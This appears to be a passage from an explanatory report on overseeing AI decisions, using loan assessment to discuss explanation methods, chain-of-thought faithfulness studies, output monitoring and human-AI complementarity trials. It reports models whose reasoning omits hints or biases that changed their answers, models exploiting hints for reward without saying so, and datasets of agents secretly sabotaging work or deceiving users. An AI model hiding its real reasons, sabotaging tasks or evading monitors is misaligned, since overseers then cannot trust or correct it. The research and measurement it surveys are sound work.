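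An auditor usually wants to know whether a system relies on something it shouldn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that verifiably relied on an artefact in the training images, then tested whether three types of explanation would reveal it to a user who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also raised false alarms about networks that did not rely on any artefact. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods on this task and reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some of them may be effective.

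Mathematical limits also apply to SHAP and integrated gradients, which many users consider more reliable than simpler methods. SHAP divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the features, so that the shares add up exactly to that difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call this property completeness. Their proof covers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that when a system merely adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends only on its own effect. They show that for any reasonably flexible kind of system, including most neural networks, a user of such a method cannot in general do better than random guessing about how the output would change if a feature changed. Raising a feature with a positive share may not raise the output, and changing a feature with a share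 of zero may still affect it.

The two lenders above illustrate the difficulty. If SHAP compares the applicant with someone who has neither problem, it gives each feature a share of exactly 0.5 at both lenders, so the explanation does not distinguish them. The theorem covers the general case, and a user who knows more about the system, for instance that it is linear, can do better. As a simple alternative to attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the system many times with that feature changed. A lender that wants to know whether more collateral would have changed a decision can rerun the system with more collateral, and may then not need the attribution.

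### What language models leave out of their reasoning

A chain of thought comes from the same model as the answer, not from a separate program, but it can still omit something that influenced the answer. To test for this, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

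Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so length does not indicate completeness. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

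Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relation to model size. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% for hints that the model had given the same answer before.

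DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge applied a broader standard. The choice of judge does affect the score. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. No single percentage from these tests deserves much confidence, but every version found many cases in which a hint changed the answer and the reasoning did not mention the hint.

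The final replies, normally the only part a refused applicant would see, mentioned the hint less often than the reasoning did. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned it in about 87.5% of Young's cases, and the replies in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

A model that assesses loans would also get much of its information from documents it retrieves rather than from the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They gave 15 open models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model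 had to infer the leaning. When an answer followed the user's leaning, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

On all 15 models, this appeared in the reasoning less often when the evidence came through a tool than in a message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. It also appeared less often for raw material than for summaries. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between message and tool on seven models and widened it on four.

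Gema and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the exchanges and score how much each answer had been tailored to the user. They measured its success by the probability that it would rank a tailored answer above an untailored one, where 0.5 is guessing. The monitor reached 0.71 to 0.73 when it could read the reasoning. Most of what it could detect was already visible in the answer, since including the reasoning added at most 0.02 when the evidence was in the user's message and nothing detectable when the evidence came through a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more from the reasoning.

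Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful explanations without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard test questions with nothing added, and found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others but not entirely faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues tested loan applications, and Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where changing the applicant's religion had flipped the decision.

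In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text cannot record everything a large network computes. They took cases that had failed the hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. By this measure, more than 20% of the failed cases counted as faithful in many settings, and 60% in one. They also generated many responses to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model, but below 50% for two others. When the hint was in the question's metadata, generating more responses hardly raised this chance.

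They are right that an omission does not make the rest of the text false, but the omission may be what matters to someone trying to control the system. A loan officer reads one response, not 16. If religion changed the decision, accurate remarks about debt will not help her notice.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose title *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* Zaman and Srivastava are answering, do not want to abandon chains of thought either. They recommend using them for communication and monitoring, but not treating them as sufficient evidence of how a model reached its answer without further checks. What kind of check is needed depends on the failure:

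- Changing the input can reveal an influence that the reasoning leaves out.
- Careful reading can reveal an error that the model corrects without saying so. For example, it might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16 and then continue with the correct value of 13.
- Some shortcuts show up only inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by something like looking up the sum of two rough values, but when researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method of carrying digits that children learn at school.

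Many researchers skip such checks. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% make central claims that depend on the text being faithful. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

### Norvig's loan case in numbers

Norvig's alternative was to look at many decisions together. Some invented numbers show how many it takes and what they can prove. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B. Chance alone produces some difference between any two groups, and the standard error measures how large such differences typically are. With n applicants in each group, it is

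√(0.60 × 0.40 / n + 0.45 × 0.55 / n).

With 1,000 applicants per group, the standard error of the gap is 2.2 percentage points. The 15-point gap is about 6.8 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. With 20 applicants per group, the lender approves 12 from group A and 9 from group B. The standard error is then 15.6 points, so the same gap is about one standard error, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

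By a common rule of thumb, a difference is worth taking seriously when it reaches two standard errors, which would require about 87 applicants per group here. Smaller gaps require many more. A lender that approved about half its applicants would need nearly 1,500 per group to detect a gap of 3.7 points, the size of the religious difference in Claude Sonnet 4's decisions.

A gap does not prove bias, even when chance cannot explain it. The next table shows two invented lenders, X and Y, which each approve 60% of group A and 45% of group B.

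| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Lender X, enough collateral | 560 of 800 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Lender X, too little collateral | 40 of 200 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Lender Y, enough collateral | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Lender Y, too little collateral | 200 of 500 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |

Lender X treats applicants with the same collateral alike, and the gap between its groups arises entirely because fewer people in group B have enough collateral. At lender Y the two groups have the same collateral, but group B does worse at both collateral levels, by about 7 and 3 standard errors. Krishnan's argument that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias therefore holds only if the distribution includes comparisons like these, between applicants with the same collateral.

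The comparison alone does not establish whether either lender is at fault. Lender Y might have a defence if applicants in group B have larger debts, and lender X might be at fault if its valuers routinely underestimate the value of group B's property. An auditor can compare applicants on more features, but will soon have too few applicants who match. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, more than the number of applicants in either group. Statistical models can take more features into account with the same data, but they require assumptions about how the features combine.

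Changing one feature of the same application avoids much of this difficulty. Arcuschin and colleagues looked only at pairs of applications in which the decision flipped, and tested whether more had flipped in one direction than in the other. With only 2,500 applications, they found an imbalance for religion that chance would produce less than once in a million times. But the auditor must be able to run the system and must know which feature to change. The study partly automated the choice of features by having a language model read 30 of the inputs for each task and propose features that might matter. Earlier manual studies had not covered some of the features that proved influential, such as the formality of the writing.

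### What output monitoring needs and what it misses

Anyone who wants to monitor a lender by its outputs needs four things:

- Volume: the lender must make enough decisions for chance to average out, within each group and each level of collateral.
- Time: loans can take years to go bad, and the lender may have replaced the system by then.
- Group labels: a lender that never asks about religion cannot compare approval rates by religion. It can guess from names or addresses, but it will make mistakes.
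- Known outcomes: these are missing for refused applicants, unless the lender approves a small random sample of them and accepts that some will not repay.

Even a monitor that has all of these will miss some failures. If a system makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 decisions, a random audit of 1,000 decisions has only about a 10% chance of including one. A record is also little help in predicting how a system will behave in conditions that have not yet occurred. A lender whose data come from a decade of rising house prices does not know how its system will behave when prices fall. If the test data have the same defect as the training data, a system that has learned the defect will score better because of it.

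Other checks cover some of these gaps. Testing before use can include situations too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Random audits can examine decisions that nobody has complained about. Drift detection tracks changes over time in the incoming cases or in how well the system handles them. Logs let investigators reconstruct a decision afterwards, and incident reports record failures too unusual to show up in an average.

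Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that this work needs at least three layers of people. In their hospital examples, a radiologist corrects errors in one patient's report as they occur. Developers follow the system over days or weeks and retrain it if its performance drifts. A compliance officer can require retraining based on patients' reports. Checking group fairness belongs with the slower monitoring across many patients, because the radiologist sees only one at a time.

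### Faults that good test scores hid

Looking inside a system has had its clearest successes in finding defects that the training and test data share. In the 1990s, researchers compared several methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another method trained on the same data produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home.

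Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described it with colleagues in the 2015 paper *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem, but they decided not to use the neural network on patients because they worried that the network had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had spotted. The paper presents a readable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque methods the team tried. This model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but doctors could see and remove it.

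Test scores could not have revealed the fault, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so "low risk" was the right prediction for them. Monitoring outcomes would have revealed it eventually, but only after some of the patients sent home had died. The researchers inferred the danger from a different model that they could read, not from an explanation of the neural network. This supports Peng's preference for readable models more than it supports post-hoc explanation.

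The standard example for post-hoc explanation is an image classifier that Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined, most fully in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). The classifier recognised horses well in a standard set of photographs. Heat maps of the pixels its answers depended on showed that it often relied on a copyright tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse after the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a sports car as a horse after they added the tag to the car's picture.

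Ribeiro and colleagues found something similar in a text classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

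People could recognise each of these faults on sight, since anyone can tell that a copyright tag is not part of a horse. The blurred backgrounds in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study were much harder to recognise, and explanations mostly failed to reveal them. The successes are also famous examples rather than a representative sample, and nobody knows how many similar faults other researchers have missed in heat maps. Lapuschkin's team did not rely on heat maps alone, either. They confirmed that the classifier depended on the tag by removing it and moving it to another picture.

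### Which failures each method can detect

The methods differ in what they can detect and how soon they can detect it. This table is a judgement based on the evidence above, and individual systems will vary.

| Failure | Reading explanations | Changing inputs and rerunning | Monitoring outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against a known group | Unreliable, as the explanation may omit it | Good, if the file states or implies the group | Good, with enough cases and relevant comparisons |
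| Reliance on a visible artefact in both training and test data | Good, if someone recognises it | Good, once someone suspects it | Poor until conditions change |
| Reliance on an artefact that is hard to see | Poor | Good, once someone suspects it | Poor until conditions change |
| Low accuracy for one group, such as patients with dark skin | Poor | Limited | Good, if outcomes are known |
| Gradual decline as conditions change | Poor | Limited | Good, after a delay |
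| A rare error with an odd-looking reason | Fair, if someone reads that case | Limited | Poor |
| A rare error with a plausible reason | Poor | Limited | Poor |

Changing a system's inputs and rerunning it works well, though it gets less attention than explanations or monitoring. It can be applied to a single decision, so Ohashi's portfolio manager could use it on the day to check whether the strange portfolio survives small changes to the assumptions behind it. It also shows what the system responds to without relying on the system's own account, but it doesn't show whether the response is sensible.

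Rare errors with plausible explanations are the hardest to catch, because the explanations raise no suspicion and there are too few cases to form a pattern in the record. Someone would have to know from another source that the answer was wrong, as the loan officer knows about the parental leave.

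## How much human judgement can add to an AI system's decisions

A loan officer who knows about an applicant's parental leave can correct an error that neither an explanation nor the lender's records would reveal. What this is worth to the lender depends on how often she is right when the system is wrong, and on whether she can recognise those cases. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use three terms to measure it:

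- The opportunity is the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong.
- The risk is the share of cases in which the AI is right and the person is wrong.
- The oracle is an imaginary chooser that sees both answers and picks a right one whenever there is one.

An oracle's accuracy is the highest anyone could achieve by choosing between the two answers. Nobody can build an oracle, because it would have to know the right answers already.

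Let B be the share of cases that both the person and the AI get right, Ω the opportunity and R the risk. The person's accuracy is B + Ω, the AI's is B + R, and the oracle's is B + Ω + R. The oracle's accuracy exceeds the AI's by Ω and the person's by R, so it exceeds the higher of the two by the smaller of Ω and R. If Ω or R is zero, the lender loses no accuracy by relying only on the more accurate of the person and the AI.

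### A reviewer with 1,000 cases

Suppose that a person and an AI system each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 600 | 200 |
| AI wrong | 100 | 100 |

The AI is right in 800 cases (80%), the person in 700 (70%) and the oracle, which chooses perfectly between them, in 900 (90%). The opportunity is 10%, so the oracle gains 10 percentage points over the AI. The risk is 20%.

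If the person reviews the AI's answers and makes the final decisions, she might correct 50 of its errors but overturn 60 of its right answers. The pair would then get 800 + 50 − 60 = 790 cases right, or 79%. That is much better than she would do alone, but slightly worse than the 80% the lender would get by using the AI alone.

The reviewer does better than chance at choosing when to overrule the AI, but not well enough to improve on its decisions. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree, which happens in 300 cases here. If she picked disagreements at random and insisted on her own answer, she would be right a third of the time. She is right in 50 of the 110 cases where she overrules the AI, or about 45%, but a reviewer improves on the AI only if she is right in more than half of such cases.

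When the officer and the AI disagree, an explanation is useful only if it helps her tell the 100 cases where she is right from the 200 where the AI is. If she knows about the leave, learning that the fall in income produced a low score would help her do this. If an explanation only made her trust the AI more, she might correct 25 of its errors and overturn 30 of its right answers. That would raise the pair's accuracy to 79.5%, still below what the AI achieves alone. An explanation could also expose a mistake in one of the 100 cases that both got wrong, which would be a gain beyond the oracle's, but she would have to notice a flaw in an argument for a conclusion she already accepts.

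### Why different errors matter more than equal skill

How much the person can add depends on how often she is right when the AI is wrong, which the two accuracy figures, 80% and 70%, do not determine. If her errors were unrelated to the AI's, she would be right on 70% of the 200 cases it gets wrong, and the opportunity would be 14%. If she also got all 200 of those cases wrong, the opportunity would be zero.

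Shi and colleagues measure the overlap as the share of cases that both the human and the AI get wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were unrelated. In the example, this is 10% − (30% × 20%) = 4%. The overlap reduces the opportunity by the same 4 percentage points, from 14% to 10%.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied this overlap with pictures. They distorted 1,200 photographs of objects such as bears, boats and ovens to four degrees, and collected nearly 29,000 classifications from 145 people. Five neural networks classified the same pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each, taking each one's confidence into account. It also estimated how much the two members of a pair tended to favour the same labels.

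The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. A person paired with a network could therefore beat two people even when the network was less accurate than a person, and could beat two networks even when both were more accurate than the person. A somewhat weaker judge who makes different mistakes can give a more useful second opinion than an equally good one who makes the same mistakes.

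Skill still matters, though, because mixed pairs outperformed pairs of people or pairs of networks only when the difference in accuracy between their members fell within a fairly narrow range. AlexNet, the weakest network, was not always a better partner for a person than another person was. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that even completely uncorrelated errors would widen the range of accuracy differences but not remove its limits. Their result is about whom to add to a team, not whether a bank should keep a reviewer.

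*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a task where language models have the advantage. Neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, tried to tell real summaries of neuroscience studies from copies with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate, but adding a human expert improved every combination of models. A model also did better with a human partner than with another model.

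Teams with a human reliably beat teams without one only when the researchers took into account how confident each member was. The researchers had also deliberately chosen models and questions for which the gap in skill between humans and models was small. They expect the benefit of adding a human to shrink if models keep improving, because a human could not improve the answers of a model that was never wrong.

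In both studies a formula combined the answers, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a machine. People who combine their own judgement with a system's output can easily count the same evidence twice. A loan officer reads an applicant's income and debts, forms a favourable view, and then sees a favourable score that the system calculated from the same figures. The score adds little to what she knew, but it may feel like independent confirmation. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

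*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models the benefit of AI advice as the value of the new information in it, minus a penalty for the way people misuse the advice. When the person and the AI have largely the same information, the penalty is so large that having the AI advise the person is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

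*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. A rational person with the AI's advice would always do at least as well as the person or the AI alone. Real people misjudge how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own and give its advice too little weight. By the paper's estimates, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, did better alone than with a person, even though its evidence overlapped less with the person's than Llama-3.1-8b's did. With Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model, the person was about as likely to help as not.

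### Three trials with general-purpose models

Three recent studies measured what people can add when they check the work of general-purpose language models. Rishub Jain helped lead all three, so their results are less independent than those of three separate teams. Each study tested routing, in which a program decides case by case whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. The programs had no access to the right answers, so they relied mainly on how confident the person and the AI each were.

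The most encouraging result comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study. Online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI checker with a search engine judged the same sentences and was right on 87.7% of them. Individual workers averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote of the workers on each sentence was right on 80.6%.

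The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the proportion of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' answers for these sentences and the checker's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, or about 30 more right answers out of 1,918 than the checker gave alone. The researchers chose the 62% threshold and measured the gain on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

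*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a wider range of work. The questions covered graduate-level science, facts that require a web search, long reading passages, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly. The majority answer of three non-experts was right 49.9% of the time.

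The best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it does not establish that routing helped. The opportunity, meaning the largest gain routing could have produced, was 8.9 percentage points, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%.

Shi and colleagues looked for tasks where humans could contribute more. They assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets, including questions about local customs, decisions about whether a household robot should obey an instruction, and records of AI agents that may have been secretly sabotaging their work. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters and took the most common answer of three raters as the human answer. The AI systems were Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash Preview from Google.

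People without assistance were about as accurate overall as the models, at 62.5% compared with 65.3% for Sonnet. People were right and Sonnet was wrong in 12.7% of cases (the opportunity), while Sonnet was right and people were wrong in 15.5% (the risk). An oracle that chose the correct answer whenever either had it would therefore have reached 78.0%. With Gemini, the opportunity was 13.2% and the risk was 14.2%.

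As Steyvers and colleagues found with pictures, errors were less correlated between a person and a model (0.41) than between the two models (0.60). An oracle choosing between Sonnet and Gemini would have reached 74.9% on the test items, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for one choosing between people and either model. An organisation that wants a check on one model's work may therefore get more from people than from a second model of similar accuracy, if it can tell when to believe the people.

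Routing mostly failed to do so. The next table compares the three studies' results for people working without assistance. The figures for Shi and colleagues come from the 3,163 items they reserved for testing, with Sonnet as the AI.

| Study | AI alone | People alone | Best routing | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | About 78% |
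| Shi and colleagues | 67.0% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

The Sonnet result was one of the better ones. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

### Why routing misses the useful corrections

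Confidence can match average accuracy and still be useless for routing. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of its cases and reports 80% confidence on every one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the lender choose which cases to send to the loan officer. Routing requires confidence to be lower on the AI's errors than on its right answers.

Jain and colleagues had a confidence measure that helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, at least for checking facts, but Xu and colleagues found none for detecting deception. On the deception transcripts, GPT-5-mini was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Xu and colleagues tried 19 measures of confidence and 20 ways of adjusting them, and none did appreciably better. In the sabotage records, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining highly confident.

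Some of the mistakes in the later study were just as consistent. When Shi and colleagues asked whether a robot should carry out an unsafe household task, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 tasks that the raters got right. The raters were also unanimous, but the rule settled ties in the AI's favour, so it discarded all 39 corrections. Three routers all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections on tasks about safety and deception, compared with only 3% or 4% on the other tasks.

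A lender that sends only low-confidence applications to its officers would have the same weakness, because the officers would never see the applications that the system gets wrong with high confidence. They would see some of these if they also reviewed a random sample of the high-confidence decisions, but they would have to review many correct decisions too.

### When assistance reduces human corrections

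People often see an AI's advice before they answer, and this can change which of its mistakes they catch. Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance. In one, Sonnet gave three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

Assistance hardly changed overall human accuracy, which was 62.5% without it, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidate answers. On the items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's smaller questions. These losses didn't show in the overall averages because people became more accurate on the items that the models got right, by 7.3 and 11.5 points.

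The fall left fewer opportunities for humans to correct Sonnet. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items, so the share of all items on which Sonnet was wrong and the human was right shrank from 12.7% (34.7% × 36.7%) to about 7.1% (34.7% × 20.6%). Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would have had little more than half as many human corrections to choose from.

In one item, a user asked whether music could have bad effects, and raters had to judge which of two replies the user preferred. The replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a movie the user had watched. All three unassisted raters correctly chose that reply. All six assisted raters chose the other one after reading arguments from both models that the movie question was out of place. The user had presumably mentioned the movie earlier in the conversation, but neither the models nor the raters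 had access to that part. The models' criticism was reasonable given the text available to them, but it persuaded raters to choose the wrong reply.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. The assistants also had no web search, while the comparison versions of the models had it on two of the datasets. This could explain much of a 26-point fall in accuracy on one set of factual questions when raters saw Sonnet's candidates. The losses on AI errors were large and similar for both kinds of assistance, but it would take a randomised trial to show that the assistance caused them.

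Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with brief explanations. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they did not distinguish very well between the two. Unlike people in the later study, they did not become worse at catching errors, but their accuracy had little room to fall, since unassisted people were right on only 19.3% of the questions that the model got wrong.

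The form of the assistance seems to matter. Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of their checker's output, using the sentences on which it was least sure:

- With only search results and quotations from web pages, workers improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the checker judged correctly. On those it judged wrongly, they scored 64.0% against 61.5% without assistance, a difference that may be due to chance.
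- When workers also saw the checker's reasoning and its verdict, they reached 86% where the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted workers where it was wrong.
- When they saw two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, they did about as well as without assistance. The researchers suspect that many ignored the long text.

Quotations give a worker something to check without also giving her a conclusion to accept, as a verdict with reasons does. The system could likewise show the loan officer the file entries it relied on, without the score. She could then notice a fall in income among them and remember the parental leave.

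When workers saw the AI's evidence but not its verdict, routed accuracy reached 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because workers from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, more experienced workers reached a routed accuracy of 90.3% without any assistance. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A lender that tested an explanation on newly hired loan officers could not assume that it would still help them a year later.

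People can add a lot even when they know less than the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with two AI systems as teammates. Alone, they got slightly more than a third right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. Together they got 81.7%, more than the roughly three quarters they would have got by always choosing the better AI for each question. People gave an answer that neither system had given only 7.7% of the time. Most of the improvement came from people recognising that their first guess was wrong and switching to an AI's correct answer.

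Choosing between two AI systems' answers may be easier than deciding whether to overrule one, because the person at least knows that something is wrong when the systems disagree. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews pooled results from experiments on human-AI teams in which people repeatedly made decisions worse when the AI was already the stronger partner, unless the collaboration was carefully designed.

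### What remains of the "broad" human

Korteling and colleagues' division of labour, which treats people as the broad partner, made sense for a system that could only score loans. Anyone who still defends it needs to say what people are broader at, because Sonnet answered questions in all eight of Shi and colleagues' datasets, on subjects as different as local customs, robot safety and sabotage, and was on average slightly more accurate than a vote of three people.

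Xu and colleagues compiled a list of human strengths from their results. In conversations with a tutor that had a hidden aim, people noticed social manipulation, such as steering the user towards revealing a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at noticing suspicious links. In the sabotage records, people recognised misconduct that resembled everyday fraud, while the model caught wrong amounts hidden in routine work. People also did better on some factual questions that a single web search could answer, while the model was better at questions that required several steps.

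Shi and colleagues gave this list of patterns to another model, GPT-5.4-mini, and had it decide from the text of each question whether a person or an AI should answer. Average accuracy over the eight datasets was about one point lower than that of the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was higher than the AI's for detecting lies and lower for questions about customs. People evidently have strengths, but these seem to depend on the task and the model, and general descriptions such as "common sense" or "context" are too vague for a lender to use in deciding which files to send to an officer.

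The figures for opportunity probably overstate what people would add to an average task. Shi and colleagues excluded tasks on which their screening model scored 70% or more, because people would have little left to correct. They reviewed more than 40 collections of test questions, and most often rejected one because a model already answered nearly everything correctly. On two of those collections, about hidden flaws in software and models that cheat on their tasks, the model scored about 96%. The opportunity can't exceed the AI's error rate, so on these two it could be at most about 4%. Models more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini are now available, and as their error rates fall, there is less for people to correct.

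These trials may also understate the human contribution in other ways. The raters were members of the public recruited online, and specialists might do much better on graduate-level science or in a hospital. More importantly, the raters and the models worked from nearly the same material, whereas the officer who knows about the parental leave has a fact that isn't in the file. Her advantage comes from access to information and has little to do with general intelligence, so a more intelligent model with the same file would not remove it. The lender could remove it by adding a question about leave to the application form. A language model, unlike an ordinary scoring system, might even ask the applicant about the fall in income.

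Jain and colleagues also argue for keeping people involved because people decide what they want, and so are by definition more accurate than any AI when the task is to satisfy human preferences. This is convincing about someone's own preferences but much less so about other people's. Shi and colleagues' raters had to guess which of two replies another person had preferred, and they were right in 46.1% of the test cases, against 53.4% for Sonnet. The missing parts of the conversations may have affected both scores. Still, a reviewer in an office usually has to judge what somebody else would want, and she will not necessarily do it better than a model.

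They also warn that advanced AI systems might sabotage the checking of other AIs. People are then valuable because they are independent of the systems they check, even if less accurate. Shi and colleagues' correlations support the weaker claim that people and models make different mistakes, though none of their models was trying to deceive its overseers. A person who reads a model's argument before forming her own view loses some of that independence.

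*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, apart from ethical and legal reasons, a person should take part in a decision if she could do as well by always following a more accurate AI. For a broad system, this question has to be answered by measuring performance on the particular task. A lender could have its officers decide a random sample of applications before seeing the AI's score, then compare the officers' decisions and the scores with whether the borrowers repaid. To check refusals, it would have to approve a few applicants it would otherwise have refused. It could then estimate the opportunity and the risk for its own officers, and see whether the cases that only the officers get right share any features they could recognise in advance.

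## Experiments on whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

A lender can run an experiment to test whether explanations would help its officers overrule the system when it is wrong. In the usual design, three groups of people decide the same cases. One group works alone, another sees the AI's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the explanation, and comparing them with the first shows whether the AI helped at all. Researchers choose cases whose right answers they know, and make sure that the AI gets some of them wrong. Many use a simulated AI, which is a prepared set of answers with deliberate errors.

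Overall accuracy is a poor measure of human control. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and people who see its advice decide as follows.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that people follow | 64 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong advice that people reject | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 72 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

The explanation raises accuracy by six percentage points, but all of the improvement comes from people agreeing with the AI more often, and they now catch half as many of its errors. Reporting only total accuracy would make the explanation look like a success. If people agreed with the AI every time, they would get 80 answers right. Overruling the AI is useful only when it is wrong, so its 20 wrong answers show how well people can control it.

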